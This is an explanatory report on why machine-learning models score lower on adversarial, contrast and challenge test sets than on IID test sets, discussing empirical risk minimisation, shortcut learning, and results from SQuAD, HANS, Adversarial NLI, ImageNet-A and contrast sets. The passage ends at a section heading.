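# Why models score lower on adversarial and contrast tests than on IID test sets

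## Two ways of testing a model

In machine learning, a model is a program that learns a task from examples, such as film reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, or questions paired with answers. To judge the model, researchers test it on examples that were not in its training data and count how many it gets right. They can take the test examples from the same source as the training examples, or they can write, edit or collect examples that are meant to be difficult. Models often score much lower on the deliberately difficult examples, and researchers disagree about why.

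### The random split

In the ordinary test, researchers shuffle a single dataset, train the model on one part and hold back the rest as a test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, and dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s.

Both parts are samples from the same source because items are assigned to them at random. Such samples are usually called IID ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that every item comes from the same probability distribution and no draw affects any other. An IID test set is one whose items are drawn independently from the distribution that also produced the training items.

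The reason for trusting a score on such a set is a piece of elementary statistics, which Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out for programs that sort inputs into two classes. Call the unknown distribution D. The program's true error is the probability that it gets a fresh item from D wrong. Nobody can observe that number, since nobody knows D. But every test item is a fresh draw, so running the test amounts to flipping a biased coin m times, where the bias is the true error. From the number of errors one can reason back to the biases that could plausibly have produced it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error and the observed error rate differ by no more than

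√( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

In Langford's example, a weather forecaster is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ set to 0.1, the formula places the forecaster's true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, and an exact calculation narrows this to between 0.30 and 0.47. With 10,000 test items, the formula's margin would shrink to about 1.2 percentage points either way.

That forecaster predicts "not rain" every day, whatever the barometer reads. The guarantee still covers it, because the theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution. So an IID score is a sound estimate of the average error on D, but it doesn't show how the program arrives at its answers or which kinds of items it gets wrong. If one item in a hundred depends on word order, a model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right still scores 99%.

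Langford names independent draws from D as the only assumption in the argument that nobody can verify. It fails if the test items are not independent of the training items, and then, as LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* puts it, the "warranty" is broken. This is a concern for language models because developers train them on huge crawls of the web, and evaluators often cannot tell what a model was trained on. The assumption also fails if the items come from somewhere other than D. Any difference between the distributions of the training and test items is called distribution shift. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task can be the same but the vocabulary and style differ. A score on held-out book reviews remains a good estimate for book reviews but comes with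 no guarantee for tweets.

### What training minimises

The standard recipe for training is closely related to the IID test. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes learning with three components: a source that produces inputs x from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" that supplies the right output y for each, and a machine that can implement any function f from some given set. A loss function ℓ measures how far the machine's output f(x) is from y. The goal is the function with the smallest expected loss, also known as the risk:

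R(f) = E ℓ( f(x), y ), with the expectation taken over pairs (x, y) from the unknown distribution P.

Since P is unknown, nobody can compute R(f). What researchers have is n training items, so they minimise the average loss on those items instead:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ), summing over i = 1, …, n.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest R̂(f). Vapnik counts least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of ERM. Developers first train language models to predict the next word, which is a form of maximum likelihood.

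If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is exactly the true error in Langford's argument. Training and the IID test therefore estimate the same quantity from different items. The test needs separate items because ERM picks, from a large set of functions, the one that happens to do best on the training sample, so the training average makes that function look better than it is. For ERM to work as the number of examples grows, Vapnik requires the training average to converge to the expected loss across the whole set of functions at once. With a rich set of functions and few examples, even a training error of zero does not guarantee a low error on fresh items.

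None of this covers a change of distribution. As Grunenwald and colleagues note, ERM assumes that the training distribution and the test distribution are identical. They contrast it with a more demanding goal, which is to minimise the loss in the worst case over all the "environments" (book reviews, tweets and so on) that a model might face:

min over f of max over e of Rᵉ(f),

where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss in environment e. Two models can tie on the average and be far apart on the worst case. An IID test set cannot separate them, and this is the main reason why researchers began to build tests of other kinds.

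### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

One way to build a harder test is to alter ordinary test items. The most important feature of an alteration is whether it changes the correct answer.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, altered examples from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a model named BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence at the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number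 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The added sentence is irrelevant to the question, but the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang produce these sentences mostly by machine. A program takes the question and replaces names, numbers and adjectives with similar or opposite ones ("ABC" becomes "NBC", "domestic" becomes "foreign"), so that the result no longer applies to the original question. It then combines the altered question with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement. Paid online workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. In the main version, the program tries each remaining sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder version picks a sentence at random, without using the model. Both versions require that a human still judge the recorded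 answer correct and that the altered item stay close to the original.

A contrast set consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it written by experts, most of which have a different correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including one of film reviews, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). In one negative review, the writer had been "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and felt "quite sick by the end". The experts replaced "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", which changed the correct label from negative to positive. They left everything else the same, including a remark that the film got a bad review in the newspaper.

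The edits are kept small so that most of the original's vocabulary and style stays in place. A model that relies on those surface features will tend to give both versions the same answer, and one of the two answers must then be wrong. Formally, Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set around an item x as a sample of inputs x′ within some small distance of x, each with its own correct answer. They had no satisfactory measure of distance between texts, so they relied on the judgement of people who knew the dataset well, in most cases its original authors. For the film reviews, three annotators spent about 70 hours on 588 items.

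Gardner and colleagues prefer to score models by contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. This is stricter than accuracy. A model that answers "negative" to both versions of the review has 50% accuracy but zero consistency. They acknowledge that although failure on a contrast set reveals a fault, success does not prove that the model has none, since no one can write out every nearby variation.

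Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. For example, a model that labels every film review "positive" is perfectly robust to answer-preserving edits, because they never change its output, but it fails on every contrast set whose edits flip the label. A model that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would have the opposite problem. Jia and Liang call the first weakness overstability, meaning that the model treats inputs with different meanings as the same, and the second oversensitivity, meaning that it treats inputs with the same meaning as different.

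Adversarial tests can expose either of these weaknesses. The classic adversarial examples in computer vision add imperceptible noise to a picture, and the models that fail on them are oversensitive. The Jeff Dean sentence also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but Jia and Liang attribute the failure to overstability, because the model does not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. A contrast set tests for much the same fault.

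The two methods also differ in how they use models. An adversary often searches for inputs that make one particular model fail. Gardner and colleagues avoided using a model's outputs to guide their edits because they thought this would bias the edits towards that model's quirks. The only exception was a trial on a few early edits, to learn which phenomena were worth the effort.

### Items that people write or collect from scratch

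A challenge set is a test that researchers write from scratch to probe one known weakness or skill. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known challenge set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that has learned to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap will get the item wrong. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training distribution but is not the rule the task is meant to test.

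McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 10,000 test items for each of three related shortcuts. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the rest. A model that follows the shortcut should therefore do very well on the first half and very badly on the second, a pattern that general incompetence would not produce. The researchers used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the training data in each grammatical pattern the items need, so that unfamiliar verbs could not explain the errors.

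People can build an adversarial test set without knowing a model's weakness in advance. They write new items, a particular model (the adversary model) answers them, and the items it gets wrong are kept for the test. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference. A writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Writers had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model erred, two other people checked the item, and a third broke any tie. Only items that passed this check could enter the test set. In one example, the passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. This contradicts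 the passage, but the model labelled it "entailment". *Beat the AI* (2020) applied the same method to reading comprehension, with three progressively stronger adversary models.

The method is still used for much stronger systems. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists for questions at the edge of their fields and rejected any that leading language models could answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and expert review reduced these to 2,500. However, there is no comparison set of similar questions sampled at random without regard to what models could answer, so a low score on the exam can't be compared with a score on an ordinary version of it.

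### The question

When a task has both an IID test set and an adversarial or contrast test, researchers can measure the gap, which is a model's score on the IID set minus its score on the other test. This report explains why the gap is often large.

One explanation is that training to minimise average loss rewards any rule that works on the training distribution, including shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Another is underspecification: many different rules do equally well on IID data, so the data do not determine which one a model learns. A third is that the makers of the difficult tests selected items because models failed on them. The IID scores may also be too high because models have memorised test sets that were in their training data.

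## How large the gap is, task by task

Most of the well-known measurements of the gap date from 2013 to 2020. The models tested were small by today's standards, and later models have largely solved several of the tests. The early numbers still matter because the competing explanations have to account for them.

### Reading comprehension

Jia and Liang tested their distracting sentences on sixteen published SQuAD models, using 1,000 random questions from the development set because the official test set is not public. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The models averaged 75.4 on the unaltered paragraphs. Adding the most damaging of up to five candidate sentences to the end of each paragraph lowered the average to 36.4.

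Some of that fall comes from picking the worst sentence for each model. With a sentence picked at random, the sixteen scores average 46.6, so about three quarters of the fall remains. People lost 13.1 points with the worst sentence and 3.4 with a random one. Jia and Liang consider the second figure more meaningful, because taking the worst of five results also counts ordinary human mistakes.

Jia and Liang examined the questions that four of the models answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of those cases, the new answer came from the added sentence. Models did better when the question repeated a stretch of the original paragraph. For the BiDAF ensemble, which combines several copies of the model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions it now got wrong. Both findings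 fit a model that picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

The ranking of the models changed too. The ReasoNet ensemble had the best ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4, while a single Mnemonic Reader fell only from 78.5 to 46.6.

Jia and Liang also tried a cruder attack on the four models. A program searched for a string of ten words, grammatical or not, that would make the model fail, and the average score fell from 75.7 to 6.7. These strings were much less effective against models they weren't chosen for, which scored between 25.0 and 60.9. Grammatical sentences chosen against one model transferred better, and the other models scored between 31.6 and 40.3. The size of the gap on SQuAD therefore depends heavily on how much the adversary can search and which model it searches against.

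### Natural language inference

HANS involves no search. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of inference pairs from several genres, and tested them on both its ordinary test set and HANS. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, scored highest on MNLI at 84%. The other three scored between 67% and 77%.

The word-overlap rule is the broadest of the three shortcuts in HANS. A narrower one requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced". The narrowest also requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

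On examples where these shortcuts give the right answer, all four models scored at least 93%. On examples where they give the wrong answer, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three shortcuts, and the other models scored between 1% and 11%. Guessing would give 50%. BERT's average accuracy across all of HANS is about 55%, which would look like guessing if the two halves weren't scored separately.

BERT followed the rule more consistently on some sentence structures than on others. For pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", it correctly answered that the first does not entail the second 39% of the time. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was correct 0% of the time.

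The difference in labels between MNLI and HANS doesn't seem to explain the gap. MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral) and HANS has two, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment". Models trained on merged labels from the start gave similar results. HANS is also somewhat harder for people. Online workers scored 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in earlier work, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on the two halves of HANS, at 75% and 77%, so their errors don't look like the models' errors.

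HANS consists of template sentences in deliberately chosen proportions. A score of 4% measures how a model handles a particular construction, not how often it would fail on ordinary text.

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues had writers look for models' weaknesses in three rounds, against progressively stronger models. In the first round, the adversary was a large BERT trained on MNLI and SNLI, an older inference dataset, and the passages were short extracts from Wikipedia. The second round used a group of models based on RoBERTa, a more powerful relative of BERT. These had also trained on the first round's items and a fact-checking dataset. Each attempt went to a randomly chosen model from the group so that writers could not exploit one model's quirks. For the third round, the researchers added the second round's items to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, court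 and debate transcripts, and how-to articles as well as Wikipedia.

The models became harder to fool after the first round. In round one, 18.3% of the hypotheses people wrote caused a model error that other people confirmed. That rate was 8.1% in round two and 8.6% in round three, while the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The test sets hold 1,000 items in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

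| Model and training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, all data including Adversarial NLI | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, all data including Adversarial NLI | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

BERT was bound to score zero in round one, because that same model was the adversary and the test set consists of its errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got nearly half of those items right. The later rounds are more informative about BERT because writers were then working against RoBERTa models, and BERT still scored below chance.

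The scores in the last two rows are low even though training included items from all three rounds. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa on the hypothesis alone. It scored 46.3% in round two and 42.8% in round three, so access to the passage raised the full model's score by less than three points.

These scores are 40 or more points below the MNLI scores, but the gaps don't isolate the effect of the adversary. The passages are longer than SNLI premises and come from different sources, and Nie and colleagues did not collect a comparison set on the same passages without an adversary. Models might have done well on such a set, since in round two they agreed with the writer's intended label on 83.4% of all hypotheses, even though the writers were trying to fool them.

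### Images

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a similar test from photographs, called ImageNet-A after ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 200 of those classes, leaving out rare and overlapping ones so that a mistake would be serious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded images of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each image. They discarded an image if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, and finally picked clear images by hand.

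The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks misclassified, then limited how many could share the same mistake, which left 1,452. They chose 80 of these. The full test has 7,500 images.

Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, and did not use to filter the dataset, scored 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about the same. The best model they tried, an image transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. They estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

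A gap of almost 90 points is close to the maximum possible, but it applies to a small and extreme slice of photographs, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images. The photographs also come from different websites than the original test set, and a standard statistical comparison found a large difference between the two collections. Still, networks that played no part in the filtering also fail on these images. Some of the failures are easy to interpret. Classifiers tended to label pictures of hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds, and they associated snow with shovels.

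Small-perturbation attacks allow a cleaner comparison, because the test image and its label stay the same and only the added noise differs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x some chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r staying in the permitted range from 0 to 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. It found a change that was hard to see and that fooled the network for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One small network had an error rate of 1.64% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel were enough to bring its accuracy on the training images down to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors at all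 in the same network. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to compute a damaging direction in one step. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in its bad direction:

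η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) ).

This can work even when ε is tiny because the changes to individual pixels add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, and images have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

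With ε at 0.25, a kind of network that misclassified 0.94% of ordinary MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a model's label for one ImageNet photograph with ε at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

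These gaps are worst-case figures. Goodfellow and colleagues note that such inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, so a network with an error rate of 89.4% on them can still be very reliable on unaltered digits. Researchers now commonly report accuracy on both kinds of input. For example, the public leaderboard RobustBench, from which *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its data, lists each attack-resistant model's accuracy on the ordinary test set next to its accuracy under a standard set of four attacks.

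### Small expert edits to ten datasets

In all the tests so far, somebody either searched for a model's failures or aimed at a weakness they expected. Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets come closer to a neutral measurement, because the experts who wrote them did not use a model to guide their edits.

One to five people edited each dataset. Most edits took one to three minutes, and three people finished the 947 edited items for DROP, a reading dataset about numbers, in about 16 hours. Edits for grammatical parsing took longer, 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences could be altered in the desired way and the annotator then had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

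The edits differed by task. In PERSPECTRUM, where a model judges whether an argument supports a claim, annotators negated the claim, for example by changing "worn" to "banned" in a claim that school uniforms should be worn. In BoolQ, they changed a yes-or-no question from whether the athlete Deion Sanders ever won a World Series to whether he ever played in one. In NLVR2, which pairs a sentence with two photographs, they changed either the sentence or a photograph.

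Gardner and colleagues then took a model at or near the state of the art for each dataset, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on both the original and edited items.

| Dataset | Task | Contrast sets | Edited items | Original score | Edited score | Change | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 479 | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | −15.3 | 30.1 |
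| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | −9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 239 | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | −9.9 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | −18.7 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | −4.6 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 623 | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | −25.7 | 39.0 |
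| Quoref | Reading with pronouns to resolve | 415 | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | −15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new case | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | −15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 70 | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | −15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | −24.0 | 8.0 |

Every model scored lower on the contrast sets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. People's scores fell much less on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues measured them. The models' drops are far smaller than those on HANS or ImageNet-A, as one would expect when nobody chooses items to make models fail.

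Gardner and colleagues warn that the drops are not directly comparable across tasks, so ranking tasks by the size of the drop does not show that models understood film reviews well and arithmetic badly. The tasks use different metrics. IMDb and PERSPECTRUM are scored by accuracy on a choice between two labels, where guessing gives about 50%, while DROP and Quoref use F1, and ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match. The models and their original test scores also differ. On IMDb the error rate rose from 6.2% to 15.8%, a factor of about 2.5. DROP's shortfall from a perfect score rose from 20.1 to 45.8 points, a factor of about 2.3. By that measure IMDb shows the larger deterioration, although its drop in points is less than half as big.

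The samples also vary in size. PERSPECTRUM has 217 edited items, so the 95% margin of error on its edited score is nearly five points either way, about as large as the drop.

Extra reasoning steps do not seem to be the main reason for DROP's large drop. Annotators sometimes added a step when they edited a question, which might have made it harder for any reader, but in a sample of 100 edited items the model did best on these questions (67.5 F1). It scored 53.2 when the edit reversed the meaning of part of the question, for instance from "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when the edit changed the order of events. The groups are small, so these results are only suggestive.

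### How much the consistency scores add

A model that makes errors on both the original and edited versions of test items will have a consistency score below its accuracy on either version, even if the errors are unrelated. The low consistency scores in the table, such as 17.6% for ROPES, therefore don't by themselves show that a model cannot tell an item from its edited version.

If each contrast set contains one original and one edit, and a model's errors on the two are independent, the share of sets in which it gets both right equals its accuracy on the originals times its accuracy on the edits. By this report's own calculation, that product is about 79% for IMDb (0.938 × 0.842) and about 15.5% for ROPES (0.477 × 0.325). Gardner and colleagues observed 77.8% for IMDb, and the observed share for ROPES was 17.6%.

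The share of sets in which the model gets both items right is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b, however the errors are related. The table shows this range for the five datasets with one edit per set.

| Dataset | Expected if errors are independent | Possible range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79.0 | 78.0 to 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 77.4 | 76.0 to 85.7 | 78.8 |
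| ROPES | 15.5 | 0 to 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | 5.3 | 0 to 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | 29.8 | 10.7 to 46.0 | 17.3 |

The calculation is approximate because the two accuracies may cover different items. They evidently do for IMDb, where the observed figure lies just outside the range possible on identical items. IMDb is also a weak check because its range is only six points wide. ROPES is a better check, although its consistency score counts near-matches as correct while its accuracy does not.

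For datasets with several edits per set, one can estimate consistency by multiplying a by b once for each edit, using the average number of edits. The estimates for NLVR2, MATRES, DROP and Quoref are about three to eight points below the observed scores. So in most of the ten datasets, a low consistency score follows largely from the two accuracies and is not separate evidence that the model ignores the edits.

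BoolQ is an exception because its consistency is 59.0%, higher than the 17% or so we would expect if errors were independent, given almost five edits per set. The errors must be concentrated in a minority of the sets. If the sets differ a lot in size, that would explain some of the discrepancy.

UD English is the exception in the other direction, and its consistency score does add information. The parser has to decide which word a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" attaches to "talks". The annotator changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that it attaches to "demanded". Out of 150 pairs, the percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edits and 26 pairs with both correct. The parser therefore got the edit right in only 26 of the 97 pairs where it got the original right, but in 43 of the 53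 where it got the original wrong. A parser that gave both versions the same attachment would produce this pattern, because that attachment would usually be right for one version and wrong for the other. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the parser prefers to attach "with" to either "demanded" or "talks" and almost never changes that preference in response to the words that follow.

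## The view that training on the average rewards shortcuts

Gardner and colleagues tested a parser that was at or near the state of the art at the time, yet almost always attached "with" to the same word. Training had not removed this pattern, and the ordinary test set had not exposed it. The usual explanation of the gap predicts this, because training and the IID test both reward a low average loss, and a model can achieve one with a shortcut.

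This explanation combines two differences between training and a hard test, either of which can occur without the other. The test items may come from a different distribution, and the test may measure worst-case performance, whereas training optimised the average.

### A different distribution and a different objective

The training items come from a distribution P, and the test items come from a distribution Q. Training aims to give a model f a low expected loss on P, R_P(f), while the test measures its expected loss on Q, R_Q(f). For a loss between 0 and 1, these can differ by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of items. This distance is close to 1 when hardly any of the test items could have come from P, and then a low R_P(f) guarantees almost nothing about R_Q(f).

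An adversary changes the objective. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that may replace x without changing the correct answer, such as the same picture with a little noise, or the same paragraph with an irrelevant sentence added. The adversary looks through A(x) for the input with the highest loss, so the relevant quantity is

R_adv(f) = E [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ( f(x′), y ) ].

R_adv(f) is still an average over items drawn from P, but each item contributes its highest loss over A(x), a maximum that ERM never computes. If A(x) includes x itself, R_adv(f) can't be lower than R_P(f).

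Contrast consistency has the same form, except that each edited input has its own correct answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the maximum loss over a contrast set is 0 only when the model gets every item right, so consistency is one minus the expected maximum loss. Plain accuracy on the edited items is an average, so it differs from IID accuracy only because the distribution has changed.

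Some of the measurements in the last section roughly separate the two effects. On SQuAD, about three quarters of the drop in score remained when Jia and Liang picked the distracting sentence at random, so most of the drop comes from the new kind of paragraph and the rest from the search. Random noise did not fool the small digit-reading network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, so the search accounts for nearly all of the drop there. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe adversarial attacks as tests on worst-case data from outside the training distribution, chosen for one particular model, which covers both effects.

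Searching for a model's errors can produce a large gap between adversarial and IID scores even if the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting each variation of an item wrong, independently of the others, and an adversary can try 100 variations per item. The adversary will find an error on about 63% of the items (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A low score under attack is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a low score on edits chosen without using the model.

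### What it costs to fail on rare items

If a shortcut gives the right answer on 99% of the training items, a model that always follows it is only one percentage point less accurate on those items than a model that has learned the intended rule perfectly.

More generally, let p be the share of items that contradict the shortcut. Let a be the model's error rate on items that agree with the shortcut, and c its error rate on items that contradict it. The average error is

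(1 − p)·a + p·c.

If a test raises the share of items that contradict the shortcut from p to q, accuracy falls by (q − p)(c − a), where c is the model's accuracy on items that fit the shortcut and a is its accuracy on items that contradict it. A model that uses only the shortcut has c = 1 and a = 0. With p = 0.01, the same model loses 49 points on a test where half the items contradict the shortcut and 99 points on a test where all of them do. Its failure rate on contradicting items has a weight of 0.01 in training and on the IID test, but a weight of 1 on the half of HANS where the word-overlap rule fails.

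A one-point difference is easy to miss. With 1,000 test items and the 10% risk of being wrong that Langford allowed for the weather forecaster, his formula gives a margin of 3.9 points either way, although comparing two models on the same items is more precise. Errors in learning the intended rule can also outweigh the difference. If a model has learned that rule only roughly and gets 2% of all items wrong, ERM will favour the shortcut.

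However, the arithmetic doesn't show that ERM selects a shortcut. If the model can implement a perfect rule, that rule has a lower average error than a shortcut that is 99% accurate. In a training set of 400,000 items, the remaining 1% amounts to 4,000 errors, which is enough for an optimiser to learn from. The explanation must also assume either that the intended rule, in the form the model can learn, is imperfect on the training data, or that training stops before the model reaches it.

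### Two cues of unequal strength

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out the case of an imperfect intended rule in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each item has a label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner sees two cues that also take the values +1 and −1. The intended cue Z is equally reliable in every source of data, while the reliability of the shortcut S varies from source to source. Li measures the strength of each cue by its correlation with the label:

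E[ZY] = γ and E[SY] = ρ.

The intended cue is then right with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the shortcut with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

In Li's numerical example, the intended cue Z has strength γ = 0.55 and the shortcut S has strength ρ = 0.80 in the training data. The rule "answer Z" is right 77.5% of the time and the rule "answer S" is right 90% of the time. A learner that chooses between them by average training error picks "answer S", as it would whenever ρ is greater than γ.

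Li then considers two test sources. The shortcut's correlation with the label has turned negative in one, at −0.30, and weakened slightly in the other, to 0.70. The table shows the expected number of items of each kind out of 10,000.

| Which cue is right? | Training (ρ = 0.80) | Test with ρ = −0.30 | Test with ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,975 | 2,712 | 6,588 |
| Only the shortcut | 2,025 | 788 | 1,912 |
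| Only the intended cue | 775 | 5,038 | 1,162 |
| Neither | 225 | 1,462 | 338 |
| Accuracy of the shortcut rule | 90% | 35% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the intended rule | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Combining the two cues doesn't help the learner. They disagree on 2,800 training items, and the shortcut is right on 2,025 of those, or about 72%. Following the shortcut whenever the cues disagree is therefore the best policy on the training distribution, and no rule based only on these two cues can exceed 90% accuracy on it.

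Li proves a matching result for a standard training method, logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The method gives the cues weights w_Z and w_S, answers with the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S, and chooses the weights that minimise

E log( 1 + e^(−Y(w_Z·Z + w_S·S)) ) + (λ/2)(w_Z² + w_S²).

The first term is a smooth substitute for the error rate, and the second is a penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Whenever ρ is greater than γ in training, the shortcut gets the larger weight, however strong the penalty, so the model's answer always follows the shortcut.

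At test time, the shortcut rule's error rate exceeds the intended rule's by (γ − ρ_test)/2, where ρ_test depends on the new source. With ρ_test at −0.30, the gap is 42.5 points and the model does worse than guessing. With ρ_test at 0.70, the shortcut is five points less accurate than in training but still beats the intended rule by 7.5 points. A challenge set such as HANS, on which the shortcut is right exactly half the time, corresponds to ρ_test = 0. The half of HANS on which the shortcut always fails corresponds to ρ_test = −1.

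The trained model is the same in both test columns, so knowing that a model relies on a shortcut is not enough to predict the size of the gap or to conclude that the model should have learned something else. Someone who expects to use the model on data like that in the last column would be right to keep the shortcut.

Collecting more training data from the same source makes matters worse for the intended rule. If the learner picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training items, it picks the shortcut with a probability of at least

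1 − exp( −n(ρ − γ)² / 8 ).

With Li's numbers, this probability is at least 54% for 100 items and at least 99% for 600. The intended cue sometimes does better by chance in a small sample, but rarely in a large one. The convergence that Vapnik requires for ERM to work therefore makes the learner more likely to choose the shortcut here.

### When the intended cue is perfect

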